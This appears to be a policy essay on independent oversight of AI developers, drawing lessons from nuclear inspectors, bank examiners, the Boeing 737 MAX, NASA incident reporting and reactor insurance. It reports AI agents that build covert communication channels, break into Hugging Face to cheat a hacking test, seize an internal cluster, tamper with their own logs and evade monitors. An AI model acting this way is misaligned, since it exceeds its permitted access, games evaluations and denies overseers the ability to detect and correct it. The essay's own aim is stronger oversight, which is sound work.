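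Even so, the NRC nearly missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had given the NRC false information, and the NRC had seen signs of corrosion without recognising their importance. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced this decision.

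### Examiners and model validators in banks

The largest American banks have government examiners working in their offices all year, and the banks pay for this through fees. Examiners can see any record and question any employee, and their agencies can fine a bank, limit its growth or remove its managers. In 2012 one agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when a London trading portfolio lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left data about the portfolio out of its regular reports to the examiners.

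Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had 31 open supervisory warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

Regulators also expect banks to check the mathematical models they use to price loans and measure risk. Under guidance that three federal agencies issued in April 2026, replacing a 2011 version, people independent of a model's developers should test whether its theory is sound and compare its predictions with what happens. These validators usually work for the bank, so their managers can put pressure on them. In January 2012 JPMorgan's validators approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of the London portfolio. The bank later found that they had hurried under pressure, and that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their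 average, which halves the result.

The 2026 guidance isn't binding, and it leaves out generative AI and AI agents. An AI developer could still copy the basic arrangement and have its safety tests repeated by a team that doesn't report to the model's builders. But the JPMorgan case shows why a regulator should not rely on such a team alone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets employees paid by the manufacturers approve some of the work on its behalf. They know the design far better than an outsider could, and the FAA can take back any decision it wants to make itself. At Boeing, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

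The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. It relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

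The FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, including the safety assessment of MCAS. Some FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions.

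On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, bringing total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

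A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had concealed important information and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

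Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA the final say over which company employees act on its behalf, banned interference with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems. These reforms did not fix the problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and accident investigators again found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

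AI regulators will be tempted to delegate to companies, as the FAA did, because the companies have most of the expertise. The 737 MAX case suggests that regulators should decide for themselves which changes are important enough to review, because Boeing's most dangerous change looked like an adjustment to a system the FAA already knew about.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In the pledge that started this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access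 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out, but it can require some redactions.

These terms are better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their whole review, although it made no redactions.

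OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each agreement covers a limited subject, such as whether models secretly work against their developers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

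Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that Transluce does not have the same kind of access as an employee. Its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

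| | NRC resident inspector | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Compulsory fees on plants | Compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing |
| Access | Unfettered, by law | All records and staff, by law | Employee-like, by agreement | Limited subjects and models, by agreement |
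| Publication | Mostly public reports | Confidential reports | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Power to stop the activity | Yes, through the NRC | Yes, through the agency | None | None |

Bank examiners publish less about an individual company than METR does, but they can still be effective because their agencies can order a bank to change. The AI assessors' main power is publicity, so a redaction weakens their influence much more than it would weaken an examiner's.

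In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Making this disagreement public was a real gain. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

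A committee of British MPs then asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, which a bank could not lawfully do if its examiner made the same request. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and confirmed the main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

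In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest. METR does not depend on the companies' money, however. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million. A METR employee also found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks early in 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn had the same result.

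Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to defend. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work, even though Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts.

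### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checkers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), which also gives the researchers' side.

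The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. But the dispute makes the terms on staff contact more important. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team at OpenAI, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition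 that Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Even so, the company would probably find out if an employee raised a serious concern with them. Federal law protects nuclear workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. California's SB 53 protects AI staff who report certain dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but it doesn't list private assessors among the people they can tell.

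### How much an audit can assure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. The paper came out in January, before the embedded programmes began.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, and a few internal documents | Possible now |
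| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, safety cases, incident records, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the systems, computers and management to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. An auditor at level 2 might well have missed what Boeing's employees knew about the simulator test. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. By their descriptions, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall between levels 1 and 2, and METR's access at Anthropic is closer to level 2.

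They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of the main public chatbot could be accurate and still mislead people if the company were running a riskier model internally, or if thieves could copy the weights from a poorly protected research server. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including Apollo, METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of the field. But the paper also proposes a body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

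Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor checks standard accounts against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control. This is a good reason not to treat an auditor's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to inspect simple facts, such as whether the monitoring program covers every agent the company runs.

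### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers fund FINRA, which writes rules for them and inspects them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under his proposal, developers would submit models to be tested for dangerous capabilities up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan within days.

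The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls the model reasonable but raises five open questions. Companies that pay their own examiners may influence them, as banks influenced the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Allies might not accept an American industry body's judgement. The body would need guaranteed access and experts, who are scarce, and the science of testing is unsettled. The Council's first recommendation is to define what counts as safe using only non-industry money and to spend companies' money on shared testing equipment.

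That division addresses one conflict of interest, but FINRA's strength comes from law. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can expel them. A voluntary AI body would lack that power in its early years, while companies were forming habits it would later have to change.

FINRA's record also shows why an inspector's scope matters. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering one of the largest frauds in history, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA considered outside its authority.

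### Internal models and foreign models

For AI, the equivalent gap is a company's use of a model it hasn't released. A 30-day review before Heron's launch would begin only after staff had been using it for a month. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

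Outsiders can check internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public may hear least about the models that have had the fewest outside checks. A regulator should have the right to inspect a model once staff begin to use it for real work, as the draft SAFE AI Act would allow.

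A government cannot inspect a foreign laboratory without permission, but it can control its own market. The US can refuse to import medicines from a foreign factory that turns away its inspectors. A government could bar a foreign AI service for the same reason, though this does little once the developer has published the model's weights. In that case, officials can test the model themselves. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without help from either. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not how its developer uses a more advanced model internally.

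Countries could also rely on one another's inspectors, as aviation regulators do. Most regulators had accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after two crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again. A country that accepts another's AI inspections should likewise see the underlying evidence and keep the right to do its own tests.

### Inspection without probabilities

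Inspectors can check whether a company is doing what it promised without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. If 1% of an AI company's agent records show an agent getting around its monitor, an inspector who picks 300 records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the company picks the records, the inspector may find none, however many there are. The right to choose which records to inspect is therefore worth more than a large number of documents picked by the company.

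Inspectors need the skills to understand what they find, and people with those skills can earn a great deal at the companies they would inspect. A compulsory levy of 0.1% of revenue on Heron's developer would raise $20 million a year, enough for 40 inspectors at $500,000 each. The government should collect the money and hire the inspectors, who should have to wait before working for any company they have inspected.

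Inspectors also need someone with the power to act on what they report. The FAA had that power after the Lion Air crash, along with an estimate of about 15 more crashes, but it waited to ground the MAX. An AI regulator could make such delays harder by setting some responses in advance. For example, if an inspector found that a model had switched off its monitor, the company would have to stop using the model until the regulator approved its return in writing.

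## Learning from near misses and preparing for accidents

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Washington's Dulles airport in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

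### How aviation learns

The FAA responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in April 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage people from using the system. The FAA therefore gave the job to NASA, which can't punish pilots.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. An analyst removes anything that could identify the pilot, and NASA alerts the FAA or an airport if the report suggests a wider danger. The FAA can't use the report against the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But it waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in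 the past five years.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from some 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. The reports can point to a problem but can't show how common it is.

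The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents. It can compel companies to hand over documents and wreckage, and it looks for causes without deciding who is legally to blame. The manufacturer and the airline supply experts, but the NTSB writes the conclusions. It then sends recommendations to whoever can fix the problem. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to reply to those it receives, and the NTSB publishes whether it finds each reply acceptable. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but recipients have adopted roughly 80% of them.

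### How much reporting has helped

Accidents in American commercial and general aviation have been falling for 20 years even though people fly more, according to the *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting scheme for charter and business aviation. It is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to reporting, because the technology improved too. In the mid-1970s the FAA began requiring airliners to carry devices that sound an alarm when the ground is too close. These alarms would have prevented crashes like TWA's even if no pilot had ever filed a report.

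The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits new aircraft, new regulations and a joint programme with industry that studied safety data. These causes overlap, since reports help engineers decide what to build. For example, NASA traces the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners partly to its reporting system. Changes that needed no equipment are better evidence that reporting helps. Reports contributed, for instance, to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented by reporting "unknowable".

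The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. When reports to ACSF's scheme fell in 2025, the foundation cautioned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, *ACSF ASAP reports dip, altitude deviation still tops*, 2025). ACSF (2026) considers its data good for directing attention to dangers but not precise enough to measure how much the risk has changed.

Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA had the data before the collision but had not recognised how dangerous the helicopter route was.

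### What AI developers must report

Europe and California now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the deadlines. The table simplifies the legal definitions.

| | European Union | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
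|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | Under the code of practice, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
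| Who receives the report | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's deception category can cover an event that hurt nobody, although it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise, these rules mostly cover harm that has already happened, whereas NASA receives reports mostly from pilots who landed safely.

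The public sees little of what companies report. California will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. The limited disclosure protects trade secrets and security details, but another developer could repeat a reported mistake months before reading about it.

Companies also disclose incidents voluntarily. In September OpenAI published six cases in which agents had exceeded their limits, the first under its own disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It added four in October, including two "critical" incidents that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make the company discover it sooner.

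### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the break-in that August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it didn't intend to release. It had given many of the agents no way to contact one another or reach the internet, but they found ways to do both through a shared internal service, which they used as a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and security staff rebuilt it, erasing the messages as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

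By 8 July the agents had built another message board. They were taking a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. A few refused, but many took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

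The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. By then the agents had also turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

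OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Staff should now pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It isn't clear that any of the reporting rules would have applied. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign of damage near California's $1 billion threshold. The agents did tamper with records of their own actions, so the deception category might apply, but the company would first have to judge whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Europe's rule requiring cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days fits better, if it covers a model that was never on the market. None of the rules clearly required a report in late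 May, when an outside warning would have been most useful.

### What an independent investigation would add

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI and read records that no outsider had seen. As usual, METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigation was useful, partly because it examined the agents' reasons for joining the attack in much more detail than a company is required to publish.

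However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI missed the warning in late May, about six weeks before the attack. As with TWA 514, one group had crucial information that did not reach the people who needed it.

An AI version of the NTSB would have chosen its own dates. It could have asked the team that noticed the message board whom they had told, and required the managers who restarted the tests to explain what they knew. It could also have sent recommendations to other developers and published their replies. Similar problems exist elsewhere. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions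 in its tests.

A legal right of access, like the NTSB's, would also mean that investigators don't depend on companies to invite them. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report and negotiating redactions, it considered whether companies might stop inviting investigators. Common Dreams reports that two writers, Arnold and Llerena, have proposed a federal AI investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy groups also asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation.

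Legal powers would not solve every problem. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study and gave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. AI developers need logs that their agents can't edit, just as a flight recorder is valuable because the crew can't edit it. The NTSB often takes more than a year to publish a final report, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Its preliminary reports, which usually appear within about 30 days, are a better precedent.

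A confidential reporting system could cover the smaller events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and investigate the worst ones. There could be many to log. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that leading companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes. NASA screens every report and issues few alerts, a method that would suit that volume.

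The immunity has to protect the staff who monitor the agents, because the agents won't report themselves. An engineer who forgot to turn on a monitor should be able to tell a neutral body without being fired. The immunity should not cover executives who knowingly release a dangerous model, just as a pilot can't use a NASA report to excuse a deliberate violation.

### Planning for an AI emergency

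An emergency plan has to specify who will detect the problem, who will decide what to do, and what legal power they will use. Officials then need to rehearse it.

Zhang and colleagues report that a national plan China released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides emergencies into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in a guide with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. But current Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped.

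Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a frontier safety policy like those Western companies publish. Tests and thresholds would serve the prevention and monitoring phases, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. The proposal is practical because it adds to a system officials already use, but a developer could write itself a weak policy, as the low scores of existing frameworks show. It also adds little to response and recovery. In July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage at the company, which repaired the damage and restarted the tests. A better response plan might have prevented the restart.

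Britain has broad emergency powers but has only begun to plan for AI. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting communications, the supply of money or health services. Ministers could probably order a British data centre to switch off its servers, but not one in another country. They have little practice with this power, since they relied on other laws even during COVID-19. In March 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control of AI. In his answer, recorded on Parallel Parliament, he cited research, including a fund of up to £27 million, but named no coordinating mechanism. The government started its work on incidents involving AI agents months later.

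The United States planned for cyber attacks by people. A 2016 directive put the FBI in charge of pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. This leaves it unclear who should stop an AI agent that nobody directed. The government's cybersecurity agency held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, but RAND's assessment of global catastrophes treated response planning for AI as not applicable. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

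The July incident suggests what to include in a plan for the cloud agent in the earlier risk register entry. The victim may detect the attack first, so hospitals and cloud companies need a number to call. Every developer also needs someone on duty who can check whether its agents are responsible. One named official should be able to order a shutdown without waiting for a committee. The order should have a time limit and a right of appeal, because a false alarm could cut off services that hospitals depend on.

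An exercise could start with a call to a developer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measure how long it takes to stop every copy of a harmless test agent. Officials should track the lessons as the NTSB tracks its recommendations. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, but by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

### Insuring reactors and AI

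Preparing for accidents also includes deciding who will pay for the damage. When the American nuclear industry began, companies feared that one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for nuclear accidents, and Congress extended the act in 2024 for another 40 years.

The owner of a large US reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors share the excess, paying up to about $166 million per reactor in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the companies' liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set aside money for it. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has exceeded ten trillion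 yen, several times the American limit.

In an essay on insurance and AI, Reddy argues that the scheme also made reactors safer. Insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants, and shared liability gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. This is plausible, but the scheme's effect is hard to separate from the effects of government inspectors and the Three Mile Island accident. Reactor owners also had a strong incentive to avoid damaging their own plants. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. By contrast, an AI developer whose model damages other people's systems may still have a working model to sell.

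Reddy thinks AI is hard to insure because models change quickly, their failures are poorly understood and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Suppose an insurer puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $10 million a year, too wide a range for setting a premium. It is also often hard to prove that a model caused the harm, for instance when a criminal used its advice in one of many steps of an attack.

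Insurers normally rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

A pooled scheme for AI would have fewer members than the nuclear one. To match the nuclear pool's $16 billion, ten developers would each have to be liable for about $1.6 billion, and the total would cover less than 2% of the $1 trillion loss in the Heron example. Such a scheme could still pay for moderate accidents, and it would give each developer a financial reason to object when another neglected safety. It could not compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy that funded it.

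### When recovery is impossible

People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and notice it. AI incidents are harder to notice than plane crashes. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of its critical incidents, and its agents experimented with altering the evidence. A record of near misses will also tend to leave out the systems that are best at hiding, so a year with few recorded near misses could mean that agents have become safer or harder to catch.

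In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think governments can't rely only on making models safe or restricting access to them. They also expect AI's effects to arrive at the pace of human and organisational change, which would leave time to adapt.

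There is a good case for investing in resilience. In the register example, payments failed for 21 days at a cost of £1 billion a day. Backup systems that restored them in three days would save £18 billion, whatever caused the failure. Narayan's answer, which pointed to a research fund but no coordinating mechanism, is weak evidence that resilience is neglected. But governments and companies already spend heavily on backups, cyber defence and emergency services for other reasons, so adapting these to AI may be more neglected than building them.

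The main objection to relying on resilience is that some losses can't be recovered. Nobody can reverse human extinction, and people might not be able to take back power from an AI system that had seized it. Resilience might stop a smaller crisis from growing into a catastrophe like these, but it can't repair the damage afterwards. Supporters of resilience also see a need for prevention. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint article with forecasters who expect much faster change, supports keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems or improving itself unmonitored.

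Some AI security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Three Mile Island released little radiation and left regulators free to change the rules. A government that waits for the equivalent in AI is relying on the first serious accident being just as mild. The Hugging Face break-in was mild, and OpenAI called it a warning shot, but by early December Congress had passed none of the major frontier AI bills before it.
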